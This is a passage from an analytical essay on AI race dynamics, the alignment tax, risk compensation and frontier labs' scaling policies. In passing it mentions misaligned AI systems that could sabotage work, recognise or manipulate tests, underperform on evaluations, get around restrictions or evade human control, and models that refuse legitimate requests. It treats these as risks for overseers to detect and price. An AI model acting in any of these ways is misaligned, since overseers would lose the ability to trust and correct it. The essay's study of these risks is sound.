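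The size of the prize again matters only relative to what the labs would get anyway, so doubling both would change nothing. In the main case, the prize makes up half of the labs' combined value. If it made up a quarter, with everything else the same, racing labs would spend only 8% of their computing power on research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it made up three-quarters, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81%.

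### Acting alone, and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk but becomes much less likely to win the prize. If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formulas, the slower lab's chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1%.

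Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This follows partly from the model's assumption that each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. A lab therefore can't slow down only if others do, or speed up when a rival breaks its promise. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both, which is why they can sometimes sustain pacing without a binding rule.

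Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In the model, the Accord wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from moving faster.

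The Accord could still make the race safer. If it led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would undo part of the improvement by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending, a common rule on speed would bring the probability down to 4%.

Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work. It also leaves out the possibility that they might help by warning companies early that a rival was speeding up. But the Accord doesn't require the companies to publish audit results, so rivals might learn little from them.

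In Gan's model, full openness would be as effective as a common rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the hazard its research added. In practice, labs release their research late and keep some of it private. Their releases also reach foreign competitors, which the model omits.

Even the common rule might not be what society would choose, because it maximises the labs' combined payoff and leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone else. In the private threshold formula, a rule that halted every developer at once would reduce $r$ and $q$ to 0. But if the developer still bore only a quarter of the harm, its threshold would be about 4% instead of 1%.

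### An experiment with human players

These models assume that developers calculate their best strategy, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead models players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Suppose the final prize is far larger than all other income, and skipping safety steps makes development 1.5 times as fast but may lead to a setback. If the risk of a setback is above 33%, everyone does better when all players are safe, but unsafe development tends to spread unless the risk is above 78%.

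Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a related game on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

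Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback. Only players who won or tied could have a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. Players who chose unsafe development every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

In an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would each earn about 61 on average if the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. In the two riskier groups, players would therefore earn far more if both were always safe, but each player had a strong temptation to make an occasional unsafe choice. Against an opponent who was always safe, a single unsafe choice would win the whole prize. Even with the 90% maximum, that choice would carry only a 10% risk of a setback and earn about 99 units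 on average.

Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often with a 90% maximum risk than with a 60% one. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured separately, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the group with the 10% maximum.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people tended to copy unsafe behaviour. If a player was level with the opponent and had just made a safe choice, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent's last move had been unsafe.

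The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. A bigger lead also did not reduce the odds of an unsafe choice for players who had just made one against a safe opponent.

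Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not show what caused the choices. They found the associations only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a misaligned AI could harm rivals and the public. The prize was 100 units in every race, so the experiment didn't test whether people take more risk when winning is worth more.

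## Can better safety methods relieve the pressure?

Competing developers accept more risk partly because being careful slows them down and loses them customers. Safety methods that reduce these burdens could weaken the pressure to accept risk. Researchers call the extra burden of building and running an AI system safely, rather than carelessly, the alignment tax or safety tax.

According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. Delay was part of the idea early on. A 2017 article by Yudkowsky, listed in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment tax*, is titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) cite Christiano's 2019 use of the term and define the tax as the marginal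 cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021.

LessWrong, another online forum, also has an entry called *Alignment tax*, which describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the developer must deploy either an unaligned system or none.

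### What the tax covers

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separates the lost performance, development costs and delay that can come from aligning a model. His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that this work cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, though OpenAI could later do the same for a new model in three.

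Leike suggests measuring lost performance as a tax, equal to the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must write two answers and pick the better one to match an unaligned model, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch models easily. A tax would matter much less for AI that a developer uses only for alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next system, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of the development cost.

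The tax can also be negative. People on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, because the larger model wasn't trained to help them. But Leike notes that this comparison leaves out the usefulness lost when a model refuses legitimate requests. The precautions on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 hindered some legitimate uses, and rivals with fewer precautions became more popular, although they differed in other ways too.

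### What safety training costs in performance

Recent research has focused on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason better made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that various methods have reduced such losses but not quite eliminated them.

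*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It added synthetic data about AI to models' initial training instead of relying only on correction afterwards. This improved alignment and appeared to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method also needs no new algorithm, which should make developers more willing to adopt it.

The 2025 survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which seems too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the trade-off depends on how researchers train and evaluate the model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as whatever drop in reasoning performance safety training causes, so the tax can be zero.

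These studies measure the downsides of making a model behave more safely, but not the downsides of checking whether it has hidden aims, such as false alarms.

### False alarms as a tax

One disadvantage of being careful is that a developer sometimes halts an aligned system and loses the benefit of using it. A careless developer avoids this loss because it never halts any system.

This part of the tax grows with the value of the systems, even if the test doesn't change. In the earlier example of a more useful system, $B$ is 10, $L$ is 100 and the prior is 2%. The test halts 3.6% of aligned systems, so an overseer who reviews 1,000 systems halts about 35 aligned ones and gives up about 350 in benefits. In return, she catches 58% of the 20 misaligned systems and avoids about 1,160 in losses.

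If $B$ rises to 100 and she keeps the same cut-off, the test still halts 3.6% of aligned systems, but the forgone benefits rise to about 3,500 while the losses avoided stay at 1,160. Once $B$ passes about 33, she would do better to run every system than to use this test with this cut-off. Even before that point, her incentive to loosen the cut-off grows as $B$ rises. If $L$ had risen in proportion to $B$, the test would have remained just as worthwhile.

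### What a better test does

A better test can reduce both errors at once. Suppose researchers find a test on which misaligned systems score 3 on average instead of 2, perhaps because it is harder for the systems to recognise as a test. Aligned systems still score 0 on average, and the spread within each group stays the same. The likelihood ratio at a score of $x$ is now $e^{3x-4.5}$, and the best cut-off for the more useful system moves from 1.79 to 2.03. The table gives the results for this system and two others, all with a 2% prior.

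| $B$ | $L$ | Misses, old test | Misses, better test | False alarms, old test | False alarms, better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 42% | 17% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 83% | 42% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 69% | 31% |

With the better test, both errors become rarer for the more useful system, and the total loss from them falls from about 1,200 to about 540 per 1,000 systems reviewed. A flag is also stronger evidence of misalignment, since 45% of the systems flagged by the better test are misaligned, compared with a quarter of those flagged by the old one. This makes it harder for a manager who wants to release a flagged system to dismiss the result.

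For the most dangerous kind of system, the overseer was already catching almost every misaligned one, so a better test mainly lets it halt fewer aligned ones. A better test would probably relieve commercial pressure most in this case.

The relief may not last. In the second row, the system becomes ten times as useful again while $L$ stays at 100. The better test now misses 42% of misaligned systems, the same share the old test missed before the increase. If usefulness keeps growing faster than potential harm, tests have to keep improving to hold the miss rate steady.

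### Narrower halts

Another way to lose less benefit to a false alarm is to disable only part of the system. Suppose one feature, such as access to outside tools, provides 10% of an aligned system's benefit but would be responsible for 80% of the harm from a misaligned one. With $B$ at 10 and $L$ at 100, removing the feature forgoes a benefit of 1 if the system is aligned and avoids a loss of 80 if it isn't. Removing it is therefore worthwhile once the probability of misalignment exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2%, compared with 9.1% for halting the whole system. With a 2% prior, the overseer should remove the feature before seeing any test result.

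The same arithmetic applies to restricting where people can use a system or who can use it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a carmaker choosing whether to enable a self-driving mode only on highways or also on city streets. A developer could withhold a system from customers who would connect it to a power grid, or limit a dangerous ability to a few trusted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's full cybersecurity abilities.

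A narrow halt justifies acting on weaker evidence only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If removing the feature eliminated 10% of the harm and 10% of the benefit, the threshold for removing it would be 9.1% again. The overseer therefore needs to know which features would cause the harm, and the restriction has to work. If a misaligned system could get around it half the time, the threshold would rise to about 2.4%, and the 2% prior would no longer be enough.

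Removing the feature also makes it harder to justify halting what remains. The restricted system has a benefit of 9 and a potential loss of 20, so scrapping it is justified only if the chance of misalignment is above 31%. Without the option of a narrow halt, the overseer would have scrapped a system with a 20% chance of being misaligned. Now she runs it in restricted form, for an average benefit of 7.2 and an average loss of 4. Running it is worthwhile on these numbers, but a safety measure has led her to accept a risk she would otherwise have avoided.

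### Safer cars and faster drivers

Economists call this risk compensation. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that American safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that the rules introduced in 1966 led to more accidents but less harmful ones, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, instead describes Peltzman's conclusion as being that extra deaths among people outside the cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them. That version is closer to the worry about AI, since the people who gain from going faster aren't the only ones at risk.

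Later research disputes the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the direct benefit of the safety devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none. Peltzman now calls his study "primitive", though he stands by the basic theory.

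In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes. They found that these features had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But only 16 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse. Engineers had predicted that airbags would cut the chance of injury by about 20%, and a sample with so few injuries could easily miss an effect of that size.

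Risk compensation seems stronger among professional racing drivers than among ordinary drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers have more to gain from speeding, since it may win them a race rather than just save them a few minutes.

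### When safety work backfires

*Notes on risk compensation*, a 2024 essay, uses a simple model to show how an AI developer could cancel out safety work even without a rival. Outsiders do an amount $S$ of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, $C$. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$. The developer values the outcome at $C + k$ if there is no catastrophe and at 0 if there is one, so $k$ is the value of a world without any risky AI. Its expected payoff is

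$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

This is highest when $C = S - k$, or when $C = 0$ if $S$ is less than $k$. The table sets $k$ at 1 and also shows what happens if the developer has no use for capability above 3.

| Safety work, $S$ | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
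| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With little safety work, the developer deploys nothing risky. More safety work makes a risky system worth deploying, and the chance of catastrophe rises. If capability has no limit, that chance keeps rising with further safety work. If there is a limit, further safety work eventually makes the world safer, because the developer has no reason to go faster. The essay gives aviation as an example. Early aircraft were so dangerous that few people would fly, so making them safer led to more crashes at first. Airlines today gain little by flying recklessly, so further safety improvements mostly save lives.

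The developer is acting rationally, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.9 as $S$ goes from 1 to 4, even though the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to more than half. Whether the rest of society should welcome this trade-off depends on whether it shares the gains and places as little value on a world without the AI as the developer does.

The result also depends on safety work making very capable systems safer in the same proportion as modest ones. Developers would be less tempted to deploy more capable systems if the work mainly improved the safety of the ones they were about to deploy anyway, or if it were combined with a legal limit on capability.

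### Compensation under competition

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Trager and colleagues in which a breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance. Companies then raise performance to compete, which can cancel the whole safety gain. Risk reliably falls only when companies are already so close to their maximum performance that going further would be prohibitively expensive. Small safety improvements may therefore fail to reduce risk when developers are fairly cautious, because cautious developers have the most room to raise performance. Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

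Jensen and colleagues study competitors that divide computing power between performance and safety. They measure the safety tax by $\theta$, the approximate percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1% and the computing power used for safety stays the same. Suppose performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it quadruples the computing power for both, its performance doubles, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 93% if $\theta$ is 0.5 but falls to 82% if $\theta$ is 2.

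In this example, cheaper computing makes identical competitors safer if $\theta$ is below 1 and less safe if it is above 1. Jensen and colleagues checked this numerically for many cases but didn't prove it. The result suggests that the most valuable safety methods are those whose cost doesn't rise steeply as systems improve. The tax could be negative in a market where only safe products sell, as Jensen and colleagues expect for self-driving cars.

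*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a simpler condition, from a model by Joe Carlsmith. In that model, a developer is safe as long as it could safely handle a system more capable than any it has built. Better safety methods raise the level of capability the developer can handle safely, but they help only if it doesn't raise the capability of its systems by as much.

A more pessimistic argument is that safety measures can increase the eventual harm. *AI Safety* (2024) compares them to chalk that helps a climber get higher before she falls. If an AI system will eventually fail, and a safety measure only postpones the failure until the system is more powerful, the measure makes the harm worse. The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but the assumption that the system will eventually fail is doubtful. A safety measure may prevent the failure altogether, or allow time to develop one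 that does.

### Evidence for AI

There is little direct evidence that AI developers take more risk when safety methods improve. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable ones. But the same training also made models more useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety research can speed up AI in this way without anyone deciding to take more risk, and recommends that researchers report its effects on both capabilities and safety.

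One reader of the essay objected that developers weren't holding back much for safety, so they had little restraint to give up. The author largely agreed but expected this to change as AI became more powerful. By late 2026 it had changed somewhat. OpenAI had shelved a model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training. Better safety methods would now let them resume sooner, as OpenAI did in October after overhauling its security. That may be reasonable, but it means developers use some of the safety gain for more development.

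The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers a limited test of whether people compensate by choosing unsafe development more often when it is less dangerous. Lowering the maximum risk of a setback from 90% to 60% didn't make players choose it more often. They appeared to do so when the maximum was 10%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after the first round.

Better tests should lead developers to take on less extra risk than better safety training does, because tests sometimes reveal signs of misalignment. But the extra risk could still offset the improvement. In the example with $B$ at 10 and $L$ at 100, the better test reduces the losses from misses from about 840 to about 330 per 1,000 systems. If the developer responded by building systems with 2.5 times the benefit and 2.5 times the potential harm, the cut-off would stay the same, and the losses from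 misses would return to about 830.

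## Do developers' written safety rules allow for benefits and competition?

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). These rules work largely through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A capability threshold differs from the halting threshold, which is a probability. A system that crosses a capability threshold can do more damage, so $L$ rises, and the developer adds safeguards to bring the expected loss back down.

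How much risk the developer may then accept depends on the kind of rule it has written. For the more useful system in the earlier examples, $B$ is 10 and $L$ is 100. If the developer has promised never to accept an expected loss above 1, it must halt the system once the probability of misalignment passes 1%, however useful the system is. If its rules let it weigh risks against benefits, the limit is 9%. If they also let it discount harm that a rival would cause anyway, and there is an even chance that a rival would cause it, the limit is 17%.

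### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. An exception covered extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarized the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment did not make the acceptable level depend on how useful a model was.

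Anthropic says the promise pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. The company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

Anthropic expected the higher levels to be much harder. For example, it cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had left the requirements for those levels largely undefined, so it could have technically kept its promise by setting easy ones. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

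### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing the second part on its own. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

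The argument works if rivals would cause the same harm. But any developer can use it, including the careless ones Anthropic has in mind. If they all use it, they may all keep running systems that each would halt if the others halted theirs.

It also takes rivals' behaviour as given, which fits badly with Anthropic's other claims. The company counts its rivals' similar frameworks as a success of the original policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains this influence by saying that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If a strict promise can make rivals more careful, dropping one might make them less careful. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws others into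 a race towards superintelligence, and considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

In the rewrite's section on misalignment, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI systems could sabotage important work make a strong argument that the systems won't do so in a way that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans only to publish regular Risk Reports describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the stricter standard too but doesn't guarantee it, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If that happened, Anthropic would have to publish a more worrying report, but its plan wouldn't require it to halt.

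### Weighing benefits under version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this structure. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is the comparison between $(1-p)B$ and $pL$, although the policy sets no numbers for these quantities and no limit on how much risk a large enough benefit could justify.

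Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows why numbers matter. One of its main claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. That could mean a probability of 1% or of 0.05%. For the more dangerous system in the earlier examples, which had a halting threshold of 0.1%, a probability of 1% would justify a halt but 0.05% would not.

Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what to do. The rules are stricter for arguments about marginal risk. If the company decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because rivals pose that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how this affected its decision. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.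 If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members, must also approve the report.

An argument about benefits alone doesn't trigger that extra approval. If the chief executive decided that a model had become useful enough to justify a higher risk, the board and the Trust would learn of the decision afterwards. The policy therefore has stronger safeguards against the excuse that rivals are doing the same than against pressure from a model's usefulness.

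### Delaying only while ahead

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. The promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its lead lasts six months and the safety work takes nine, the promise stops requiring delay three months before the work is finished.

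The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it does at least as well as they do. The promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or secretive. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the promise would apply only about a third of the time.

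Anthropic can also halt when neither promise applies, as it made explicit in April 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November the company put off the initial training of its next model until at least January. But outsiders can't count on Anthropic to halt when it hasn't promised to.

### Did Anthropic start accepting more risk?

The rewrite kept Anthropic's existing safeguards in place. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The rewrite changed the rule for future models that are too dangerous for one company to make safe on its own. The old promise would have required Anthropic to pause. Now it may go ahead if it isn't in the lead, which makes it more likely to deploy models in ways it would once have called unacceptable.

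How much the rewrite raises the risk Anthropic accepts depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise. Suppose it had promised to halt at a 1% risk but would have carried on up to 15% once its rivals did. The rewrite would then leave its conduct unchanged and describe it more honestly. If it would have halted at 1%, the rewrite raises the risk it accepts. We can't tell which is true, because the situation hadn't arisen before the rewrite.

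A company's promise can influence people even if the company might later break it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic's rewrite of its policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, an employee who joined because Anthropic had promised to pause can't get back the years they worked there. Zvi describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, but he still expects the policy to influence what Anthropic does.

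### When declaring a danger is expensive

A strict rule can also discourage a company from admitting that the rule applies. If crossing a capability threshold would force a halt, the company has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it.

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and a halt would reduce the expected loss by 50 while extra safeguards would reduce it by 20. If the company would admit the crossing 20% of the time when the rule required a halt, but 80% of the time when it required only extra safeguards, the strict rule would reduce the loss by 10 on average and the milder rule by 16. The milder rule would reduce the loss more because the company would admit the crossing more often, and this is perhaps the best argument for replacing a promise to pause with a duty to report.

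The incentive can affect decisions because the evidence is often unclear. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

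Judging whether AI can automate research is just as difficult. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold under the old policy. It also admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

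In July, Anthropic resolved an ambiguity in the new version of this threshold in a way that makes it harder to cross. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without help from AI, and AI tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. That reason is sensible, but the promises to delay depend on this threshold, so the company that would lose from a delay has narrowed the conditions for one.

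Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though it was unsure about biological risks. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had decided that its policy didn't require a case about misalignment. Both steps were fairly small sacrifices compared with a halt.

OpenAI's decision about Astra had more serious consequences for the company. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached its highest threshold for cybersecurity, a level it had not assigned to any earlier model. The declaration meant stronger safeguards, and OpenAI had already paused some of its work on Astra while it investigated. So a company will sometimes declare that a model has reached a threshold even when doing so has serious consequences. But OpenAI still launched the model that month, so this doesn't show what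 a company would do if the declaration ruled out a launch. It is also easier to demonstrate that a model can break into computers than that it has a hidden aim.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made a formal allowance for rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment, and a "Critical" one needs them during development as well. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust these requirements, but only if it:

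- rigorously confirms that the risks in the wider world have really changed
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are narrower than Anthropic's. They require a rival to have released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected that rivals might do so.

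The third condition still allows risk to add up across developers. Suppose five developers each consider an extra half a percentage point of risk too small to be meaningful. If they all adjust, the total risk rises by about 2.5 points, although each has followed the rule. The last condition also allows a developer to weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could go down to 51% and still be more protective than the rival.

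| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Can benefits justify more risk? | Yes, with a public explanation | The announcement describes no such rule |
| Can rivals' conduct justify more risk? | Yes, with approval from the board and the Trust if this is a major reason | Yes, if the four conditions hold |
| Who normally decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

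OpenAI's 2025 framework was little help to an overseer who suspected misalignment. Its thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI listed deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards separately as research topics, because they didn't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, adds "loss of control" as a risk, with three provisional tiers. In the highest, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the rule doesn't mention benefits or rivals. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, which moves the burden of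 proof onto those who want to run the system. But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable and gives no probability, so it could accept more risk without changing the framework's wording.

### OpenAI's stricter rules for training

After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's stated requirements became stricter. In August, it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) on the most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in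 aviation and nuclear power.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow its releases. The company now also believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

A review before each stage should help most when the developer would otherwise continue by default. In the earlier example of the more useful system, the overseer would run it without a test and would halt it only if a test gave an alarming score. If she instead needs good evidence of safety before continuing, missing or ambiguous evidence leads to a delay. In practice, the strictness of this requirement depends on how much evidence the reviewers demand, and they work for the company that wants the release.

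These rules tighten OpenAI's own procedures but don't cover what it would do if a rival ignored similar precautions. OpenAI had apparently not published a finished rewrite of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the clause about rivals may still apply. If OpenAI used that clause, it would presumably still have to meet the standards in its legal framework.

### Fixed or adjustable limits?

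A fixed limit protects against a developer that notices rising benefits but overlooks rising dangers, though the limit is sometimes too strict.

In the earlier review of 1,000 systems, if $B$ rises from 1 to 10 and $L$ is still 100, keeping the halting threshold at 1% adds 1,500 to the overseer's loss compared with adjusting it. But if $L$ has risen to 10,000 without her noticing, her loss is about 20,000 with the fixed threshold and 84,000 with the adjusted one. On these numbers, she should keep the fixed threshold if there is more than about a 2% chance that she has overlooked such a rise. If $L$ might have risen only tenfold, to 1,000, that chance would have to be above 26%.

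A fixed limit does this only if the developer keeps to it, and some limits may prove impossible to keep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines the AI Futures Project's proposal to cap each company's risk of catastrophe at about 1% a month. Gan combines this cap with a second promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that rivals can't catch up.

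In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as hazardous as the cap allows if nobody did safety research. The research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the company spent all its computing power on it. Development at full speed takes 18 months and the permitted delay is 12, so the company has 30 months. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes at least 34 months, and the company must break either its promise to stay under the cap or its promise to limit the delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing this kind of hazard, so a company could make both promises in good faith and find out too late that it can't keep both.

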